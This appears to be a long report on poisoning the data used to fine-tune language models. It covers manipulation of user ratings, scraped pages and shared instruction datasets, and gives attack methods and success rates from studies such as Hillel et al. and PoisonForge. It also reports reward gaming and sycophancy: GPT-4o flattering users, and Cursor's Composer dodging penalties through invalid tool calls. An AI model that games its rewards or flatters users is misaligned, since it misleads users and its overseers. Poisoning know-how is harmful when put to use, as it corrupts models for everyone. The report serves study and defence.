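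Regulators have begun to act on these practices. In December 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to ten companies, its first public enforcement step under a 2024 rule on consumer reviews (Inside Privacy, *FTC issues warning letters for violations of consumer reviews rule*). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating five businesses, including Just Eat and Autotrader, over possible breaches of the law on misleading reviews (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*).

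Paid-for praise is usually correctly labelled poison, because the text and the star rating are both favourable. If enough of it mentions one brand, a sentiment model might learn to associate the name itself with positive sentiment, even though the buyer only wanted to increase sales. No one appears to have measured whether fake reviews posted in practice have this effect. Removing a review from the platform helps only if it happens before the developer copies the page, because a dataset collected earlier keeps the review until someone deletes it there too.

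Businesses can also distort the data by withholding reviews. In August 2026 a New Zealand court ordered Brand Developers, the company behind The TV Shop, to pay NZ$1,104,000, partly because its staff had posted favourable reviews without saying where they worked. The company also held back reviews of three stars or fewer unless the customer answered a follow-up email, according to News Wire's *Countdown timers and filtered reviews are now a legal risk* (2026). Training data taken from that site would have contained too few complaints, even if every published review was genuine. Fendley and colleagues note that very little research on poisoning deals with text that attackers remove, rather than add or alter.

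## User ratings as training data

Email providers trained on their users' judgements long before chatbots had rating buttons. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, describe how users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" helped set each sender's reputation score and taught Gmail's filter new rules. Spammers can open email accounts too, so some of the people supplying this training data stood to gain if it was wrong.

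Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let them keep sending from the same addresses for longer. Their detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as probably hijacked, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. At Gmail, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew the filter with false reports between late November 2017 and early 2018, according to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, but this limit is much less effective against someone who controls many accounts.

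Spam stuffed with ordinary words can damage a filter without any false votes. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues needed only about 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 to make the open-source filter SpamBayes hold back so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from running it. But the messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

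### How a thumbs up can change a fact

Training a chatbot on a user's thumbs up makes it more likely to write the rated answer again, whereas a spam vote only sorts a message that somebody else wrote.

A language model gives each possible response to a question a probability and usually picks among them partly at random. Suppose a museum is closed on Mondays, and a chatbot says so 95% of the time but says it is open the other 5%. The odds of the wrong answer are 1 to 19. Users can raise those odds by giving the wrong answer a thumbs up, without writing anything about the museum themselves. If training on their ratings multiplies the odds by ten, they become 10 to 19, and the chatbot gives the wrong answer about a third of the time.

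A rating can also reinforce more than the user meant to approve. Someone might click thumbs up because an answer was friendly, but as Hillel and colleagues point out, preference tuning reinforces every token of the response, including any false claim. If enough approved answers contain the same claim, the model may start repeating it when answering related questions.

Large developers often use ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people will like. They then use its scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Ratings can therefore affect how the chatbot answers questions for which no user rated a response. They are also weighed against other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users among the things the company's reward signals take into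 account. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves after training.

Since a rating can't insert text, an attacker has to get the false answer out of the model before rating it.

### What an ordinary user could do in the laboratory

Hillel and colleagues, at MIT and IBM Research, tested whether someone with only an ordinary user's access could poison a model through its user ratings. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a chosen false or harmful response, then gives that response a thumbs up. The attacker can't see or edit the training set, which also includes other people's ratings.

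The researchers ran the main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, and cross-checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Most training sets had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data, which stood in for honest users' ratings. The attacks had three kinds of target: facts about animals that don't exist, false financial news, and code that skips a standard security check when it connects to a website.

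First, Hillel and colleagues tested preference tuning on training examples written directly by the attacker. The tuned model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a shortened test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ordinary users don't have this access, so these figures are an upper bound on what ratings might achieve.

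The results for ordinary users, using KTO, were lower and much less even.

| Target | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | False option rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack | Original answers returned, even with up to 5,000 training examples |
| False financial news | False option rose from 34% to 80.7% | Original answers returned, even with up to 5,000 training examples |
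| Insecure code | Insecure option rose to 53% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

The multiple-choice figures look stronger than they are, because the questions about animals had only two options and a model guessing at random would choose the false one half the time. At 51%, the model no longer favored the true answer, but it chose the false one about as often as chance would predict. The results of 65% and 80.7% are better evidence that the model had come to favor the false answer.

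The attack mostly failed to plant false facts when the model was tested on the open questions, which are closer to normal use because people rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of up to 5,000 examples with as much as 40% poison (at most 2,000 poisoned examples), and the model still answered as it had before. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of answers, but an ordinary user would not normally supply half of a product's feedback.

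For insecure code, by contrast, 200 poisoned examples were enough to affect most of the open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already does is easier than replacing what it has learned. Code with and without the security check is common in public examples, and both versions work, so the model only has to shift from one familiar pattern to another. A language model judged the open-ended answers, but for code the researchers also checked directly for the flaw, which makes this result more reliable. On this evidence, a company that trains a coding assistant on user ratings has more reason to worry than one whose chatbot answers factual questions.

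The tuning method also mattered. Hillel and colleagues report that DPO produced a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions about the invented animals and 5% on open ones. These figures are far smaller than those for KTO, though the researchers call the effects comparable. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which adapts a set-up from the benchmark PoisonBench, found a similar gap with DPO and 10% poisoned pairs. The models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to what they wrote.

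### Would it work on a real product?

Hillel and colleagues tested whether honest ratings would counteract an attacker's by mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones. The model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions. However, the clean examples came from a general dataset, and the researchers suggest that these examples did little to counteract the poison because they changed the model in unrelated ways. In a real product, honest users might ask about the same news and click thumbs down on a false answer. Honest ratings should therefore protect popular subjects better than obscure ones.

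Companies also choose which interactions to train on. The most detailed public account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before training on conversations, Meta removed those that failed its privacy and safety checks, thinned out similar prompts, and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. Meta took these steps for other reasons, but they would also make it harder for one source to dominate the data.

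Meta trusted its users' clicks less than the judgements of trained annotators, which served as the main reward signal. Nie and colleagues found the clicks noisy even after extensive filtering. They trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including thumbs up, thumbs down and "love" reactions, but used only the predictions of whether a user would keep talking and whether they would give a thumbs up. These predictions helped to select responses for supervised fine-tuning. To affect the model, an attacker's ratings would have to change the predictions and then the choice of responses, whereas Hillel and colleagues had no such steps between the rating and the model.

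Researchers have worked for years on spotting malicious raters. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a paper on a public chatbot designed to learn from its users, reports large improvements from giving less weight to feedback from people who misbehave repeatedly. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) found that judging a user's whole record identified trolls better than judging each message alone, including on data from a real deployment. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) notes that coordinated trolls can overwhelm checks that compare each label with the rest of the data, because the trolls agree with one another. Ilagan proposes having several people rate each response and inferring the correct label from the pattern of their answers. In experiments, this worked even when most of the raters were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. A chatbot's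 answer usually goes to only one person, so a company would have to pay for the extra ratings or ask other users for them.

The models in the MIT study were also small. Hillel and colleagues tried GPT-5 to see whether a stronger model would produce the attacker's text, and it did in 43% of attempts. They did not train GPT-5 on the results, so the test shows only that the first half of the attack is possible on a large model. They also built the feedback logs themselves and had no access to a commercial product's safeguards.

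Some evidence from a large product suggests that a behaviour rewarded in one setting can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and one of the reward signals happened to favour metaphors about such creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to responses with that personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. Some of the model's responses that mentioned goblins then ended up in data for supervised fine-tuning, which probably reinforced the habit.

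The goblins came from OpenAI's own reward signal, not from an attacker or user ratings, and that signal would have applied far more consistently than a few hundred thumbs up. But Hillel and colleagues' attack depends on the same kind of spread, because the attacker rates responses in artificial conversations and hopes to change the model's responses in ordinary ones. The goblins make it harder to argue that such spread happens only in small models.

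### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings helping to make a model worse was an accident. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw this as a possible safety problem, particularly for people's mental health.

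OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the shift larger because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the size of their contribution is unknown. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the problem more broadly as too much attention to short-term feedback.

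Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their behaviour with that of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs up and thumbs down among their measures, so the test had some of the same bias as the training, because people who reward flattery during training are likely to reward it in the test too.

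Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

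People noticed the GPT-4o problem within days because it affected conversations of every kind on a service with 500 million weekly users. If an attacker used ratings to plant a habit that appeared only in one sort of code, users would have much less to notice. But the ratings that encouraged sycophancy came from a very large number of people who shared the same preference, and a lone attacker would have far less support.

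Other work suggests that the preference for agreeable answers is not limited to ChatGPT. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, including some that could leave users less able to form judgements or make decisions for themselves. Users tended to rate those conversations favourably, at least in the short term. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they can't show which response people liked, or whether they would have preferred a better one.

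User ratings can teach a model bad behaviour even when users don't prefer that behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions, and the share of its messages containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version. People often leave a "love" reaction at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes in reply to a user who had only typed "ok".

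### How often products retrain on their users

Companies publish little about how often they train on what users do, and the known intervals range from hours to months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its model much faster. The model, called Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. According to the paper, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid ratings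 and release a new model every few months.

Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer has a probability p of accepting, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The formula rewards whatever users accept, so it favours good code only as far as users reject bad code. A programmer in a hurry may accept a line that works but has a security flaw.

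Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, and part of the reward depends on the edits the model makes. Before releasing a new version, Cursor runs its own tests to check for serious regressions.

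This training has already taught Composer some bad habits without an attacker. At first Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

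Fast retraining shortens the time between a bad rating and its effect on other users, but it also lets a company that notices a mistake correct it within hours. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal from users is noisy and that the method needs large batches of data, which should limit what a few people can do in any one cycle. Hillel and colleagues trained their models on a single fixed collection of ratings, so their results can't show whether the effects of a small manipulation repeated over many cycles would accumulate or fade.

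## Scraped web pages

Someone who publishes a web page controls every word of it, unlike someone who rates a chatbot's answers, who can only reinforce text that the model wrote. But the publisher can't choose whether anyone trains on the page. A crawler has to find it, the text has to pass several filters, and a developer has to want it.

Most of the evidence on scraped pages comes from pre-training, the earlier and much larger stage. It is relevant to fine-tuning because developers may take pages for both stages from the same archives and clean them in similar ways. But a site that makes up a millionth of a pre-training set could make up a tenth of a small fine-tuning set on the subject it covers.

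### How a page reaches a training set

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages maintained by a non-profit. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month. It leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. The Mozilla Foundation explains that the crawler prioritises domains that other sites often link to, and that Common Crawl deliberately removes very little. It keeps hate speech, for example, because some researchers want to study it. Developers therefore have to filter out unwanted content themselves.

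Some site owners also affect the mixture by blocking crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that uneven blocking may leave training sets with more low-quality or polarised content.

After collecting the pages, a developer extracts the readable text and drops menus and other clutter. Filters then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written. The developer also deletes duplicates and selects the pages to train on.

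*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often text from outsiders gets through filtering and into pretraining data. The researchers looked for reader comments on 181,857 crawled pages, replaced comments with test messages in stored copies of the pages, and ran the copies through the filters used for a recent public dataset. They did not change any live site.

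| Step | Share that got through |
|---|---|
| The page has reader comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five shares gives 0.13%, or about one crawled page in 750. Removing duplicates did not change this share. It is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same dataset, which is 0.067%. The estimate counts every page with comments as open to an outsider, so the true share would be lower if moderators delete spam.

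These filters score a page on how it is written, not on whether it is true or who published it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public datasets that had already been filtered and deduplicated. State media publish plenty of accurate news, so many of these articles may be accurate, but their presence shows that a government's preferred version of events can easily pass a quality filter.

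### From web page to fine-tuning example

Some web pages already have the form that supervised fine-tuning needs. In a forum thread about bicycle repair, for example, the first post can become the prompt and the most popular reply the response. Researchers have also built datasets for particular tasks from Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) mentions WikiQA, for answering questions, and WikiBio, for writing biographies. People had downloaded WikiQA more than 30,000 times and WikiBio more than 19,000 times. If an article contained an error when researchers copied it, the dataset may contain that error too.

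Most pages aren't written as questions and answers, so a developer may ask a language model to rewrite them. Suppose a page about a public garden says, "The gates open at nine, and dogs must stay on a lead." The model might turn this into the question "Can I bring my dog?" and the answer "Yes, if you keep it on a lead." The page's author no longer controls the wording, but the rewrite keeps the facts, so if the page gives the wrong opening time, an answer about opening times will probably be wrong too.

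The computational-propaganda study tested rewriting on pre-training data. Rewriting removed the signal from strings meant to make a model produce nonsense or repeat instructions, but it preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change what a model believes. A developer therefore can't rely on rewriting to remove false statements unless the rewriting model also checks each claim against another source, much as Stoianov and colleagues checked support staff's replies against company records.

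### Pages that change after the dataset is made

Carlini and colleagues also produced the estimate for the image dataset LAION-400M mentioned earlier. They studied datasets that contain links instead of the material itself, often because cost, privacy or copyright prevents the makers from storing or republishing it. Each user downloads the material later. By then the site's owner may have changed it, or someone else may have taken over the site's lapsed address, so the user can receive something the dataset's makers never saw.

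In 2023, less than $60 a year would have given someone control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets that researchers studied. People still downloaded these datasets regularly, and the researchers recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have affected. The researchers served no false images. The captions were part of the published lists, so an attacker could have changed only the images.

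They also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In one dataset, only one site had changed both its owner and its images, and it belonged to a reseller of web addresses who was showing advertisements. They found no cases in LAION-400M.

A snapshot is a copy of a whole site made at one time. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the copy was made. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the site's editing history that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. They made no edits to test this, and they expected Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

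#### What maintainers changed

The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now come with a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool that checks the hashes and rejects files that don't match.

Checking hashes can discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners often resize or compress images for ordinary reasons, and the check rejects those files too. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

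For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors corrected it. They calculated that when editors reverse an edit, they do so within five minutes about 50% of the time and within a day 90% of the time. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either change. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to undo bad changes.

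Poisoning is easier to guard against when a company scrapes only a few thousand pages for fine-tuning. The company can save each page, check the saved copy and train on that copy, so later changes to the site don't affect the training data.

### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how false pages would affect a model if they reached its pre-training data. They used The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. As TechSpot reports, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which appeared in about 4.5% of the dataset's documents. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with medical misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered data produced more harmful content on the chosen topics and on medical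 subjects the researchers hadn't targeted.

Alber and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison. In one test, they used 2,000 articles to replace 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false statements about vaccines. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that, with the same share of poison, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The 4.8% increase is more informative than the 7% figure because models trained on clean data also make medical errors.

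The increase is modest, and Tangermann's statement that "the entire thing falls apart" greatly overstates it. But it would be hard to notice, because the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks in the study. A hospital comparing models by these scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean one.

The researchers experimented on models they trained themselves. For Llama 2, they only estimated what an attack would cost, as TechSpot's report shows. An account from NYU Langone, the medical centre where the senior author works, gives the impression that they put misinformation into both Llama 2 and GPT-4.

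#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the established relations between them. One entry might link "ibuprofen" to "headache" with the relation "treats". The check picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the stated relation in the graph. If an answer says that ibuprofen cures measles and the graph has no such link, the check flags the claim.

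It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines recall, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision, the share of its warnings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

These two results imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. For every 100 harmful items, the check would catch 92 and raise about 23 false alarms. If harmful items were a tenth as common and the number of harmless ones stayed the same, it would catch about 9 and still raise about 23 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Clinicians who saw many false alarms might start to ignore the warnings. The check would also flag an effective new treatment until someone added it to the graph. But it needs no access to the training data, and it can catch mistakes unrelated to poisoning.

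Poisoned medical data used in fine-tuning can be just as hard to detect from test scores. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that GPT-4o scored about the same on benchmarks after training on poisoned medical examples.

### Campaigns to influence AI models

In these experiments the researchers knew exactly what a model had trained on. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found it through a web search, though people often conclude that someone has poisoned its training data. Timing often helps to tell a search result from training data, because a search can find a page published that morning, whereas a developer usually needs months to collect a page, train on it and release the model.

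A story relayed in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* shows how easily poisoned training data is confused with poisoned search results. A journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters who were good at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app and other leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the title, the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is too short for the claim to have come from training.

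#### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites figures of more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

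The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. It called this "LLM grooming". The motive is inferred from how the sites behave, because the operators have not explained it publicly as the protest groups described below have explained theirs.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and found false narratives from the network in about a third of their responses. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (UTS, 2025).

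Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. If hardly anyone else has written about an alleged incident in a small Ukrainian town, a chatbot may cite a Pravda site because it found nothing better. The researchers describe their study as small-scale. The two audits used different prompts, so they don't measure the same thing. Ridl, a publication on Russian affairs, argues that the findings are compatible, since disinformation does best on obscure subjects. A data void doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such gaps on purpose.

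Neither audit shows that the network's articles have changed a model's weights. The best attempt to find out is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The pages are therefore available to developers, who may still filter them out.

To look for articles inside a model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large openly available model, the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material, so DFRLab couldn't test for Pravda articles. It tested older material instead:

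| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | No |
| Pages from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media | Many pages archived, but with no article text in those checked | No |

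The RT result is good evidence that one piece of propaganda reached a model's weights, but it doesn't show that the model would present the article's claims as true if a user asked about them. The failure with Doppelgänger is hard to interpret because Meta, which made the model, may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising their wording. DFRLab concludes that LLM training data "has already been compromised", but for the Pravda network it has shown only that the pages are in the archive.

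The makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed the network's sites from their training data anyway, along with other sites under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model trained with this kind of filtering. Blocking sites doesn't remove every copy of their claims, however. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites on Wikipedia, so a developer who blocks those sites might still train on an article that relied on them.

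#### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign to feed faulty code to AI crawlers, launched in January 2026. According to Red Hot Cyber, five people are involved, some of whom work for major American AI companies. On their site, they say that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and that they want to damage it. Landymore reports that they think regulation alone can't stop AI because the technology has already spread across the world.

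An experiment by Anthropic and others, in which about 250 documents were enough to poison a model, encouraged the group. But that experiment planted a backdoor, and making a model worse at programming in general is a much larger task, especially since the web is already full of buggy code.

Some critics doubt that the plan could achieve its purpose even if the code got through. In *Poison Fountain*, a Hacker News discussion, one commenter saw no way the plan would make the leading AI companies give up. Another replied that making AI worse for any period would allow time for stronger action. A third saw the project as copy protection, with good data for companies that pay and bad data for the rest, but someone else pointed out that the group's own statement doesn't describe such a scheme. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage.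 A coding model trained on faulty examples could pass the faults on to programmers who had no part in the dispute.

Reports on the project describe its published material and its goals. They don't identify any chatbot that found the project's code through a search and repeated it, or any model that got worse because it was trained on that code.

#### The Reddit group r/poisonai

A group on Reddit has had more visible success, at least with search. AdNews, which calls it both r/poison and r/poisonai, reported in August 2026 that it had gained 46,000 followers since it began in January. Members write absurd false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One story, which said that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President Vance bit him, caused DuckDuckGo's false report of the president's death.

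The timing again suggests that the false answer came from search. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, described it on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on other companies' models, which Dellinger lists. At least two of them, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b, came out in 2025, before anyone had written the story. The answer later disappeared, though a future model could still train on the posts.

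Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that AI companies will accept some poisoning in return for the vocabulary and natural speech they get from Reddit. Reddit said it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is clearly satire. A human reader can see that a story about a 205-year-old vice president is a joke, but the summary repeated part of it as news. Developers can remove one openly labelled group from a scrape much more easily than they can find jokes and false claims scattered across thousands of others.

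Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems this way, but doubts that it counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text online. Ford sees little practical difference between the group's posts and what brands do to get chatbots to mention them. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that peptide sellers are already doing this on Reddit. They have been spamming a forum for "biohackers", people who experiment on their own bodies, so that ChatGPT and Google will pick up their claims. The sellers' immediate target is search, but a developer who scraped that forum for a health assistant could end up training on the same advertisements, which, unlike the rabies story, are meant to look like honest advice.

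## Shared instruction datasets

A shared instruction dataset already consists of fine-tuning examples, whereas a developer has to collect a web page and turn it into examples before fine-tuning on it. Whoever wrote an example usually chose both the instruction, such as "Summarise this article", and the response.

Teams use these datasets because good examples are slow to write. A small firm that wants a model to summarise meeting notes might need a thousand notes with a careful summary of each. It can download a public collection in minutes and add a few examples of its own, or pay a vendor to have people write the rest.

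### Who wrote the examples

People rarely build a public instruction dataset from scratch. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, started from 83 popular datasets and traced where their contents came from. The search led to 430 datasets with 971 links between them. The information was scattered across papers, project pages and blog posts, and few people who download a dataset would gather it all.

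Unwanted material can spread through these links. Caco-1.3M, a maths dataset, contained almost 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a test for language models. The problems came from datasets further up the chain, and Caco-1.3M's makers had not added the test themselves. A poisoned example could spread in the same way.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets and found that hosting sites left the licence unspecified for more than 70% of them. A missing licence is a legal problem, but it also suggests that nobody tracked the data's source as it changed hands. The situation has not obviously improved. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face list their training datasets in the site's metadata. Of 3,338 datasets in the same audit, 34.7% had no README, the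 file that normally describes a dataset's contents.

Buyers of commercial data may know the vendor but not who wrote the data. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, point out that vendors often use contractors or crowdworkers, sometimes thousands, who work remotely with little supervision. An attacker could pay a few of them to add slanted responses, and no vendor can read every contribution closely.

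Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, admitted to sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose, but wasn't sure it made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating responses. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox spoke to, says it removes anyone it catches using a language model.

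Workers who submit AI-generated responses are difficult to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. At Scale AI, another vendor, supervisors were told to use it after spammers submitted large amounts of AI-generated junk, Futurism reports. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before any data reached customers. None of these people seems to have wanted to plant a particular behaviour, but a vendor that struggles to tell whether a person wrote a response will also struggle to recognise one written to plant a behaviour.

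### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

For PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues took 50 clean examples from each of 20 ordinary language tasks, 1,000 in all, and added ten poisoned examples of a different task, which in the main experiment was writing a poem from a title. The ten responses followed the instruction but also mentioned a year, animal, place or person that the attacker had chosen.

In the fixed version of the attack, every poisoned response used the same word or name. In the category version, the responses could use any member of a group, such as the countries of Central America. The item appeared either once or five times in each response. Four kinds of item, two versions and two mention counts gave 16 configurations, all of which Sun and colleagues tested on 12 openly available models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters.

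Sun and colleagues trained each model for six passes, then gave it 500 new titles and 500 prompts from 50 other tasks, and searched its outputs for the planted item. None of the prompts contained a trigger.

Results varied widely around the 38.8% average attack success. Attack success exceeded 70% for 11 models in their worst configuration, with the highest rate, 91.5%, on Qwen-3-8B. The exception was Mistral-7B, with a maximum of 57.1%.

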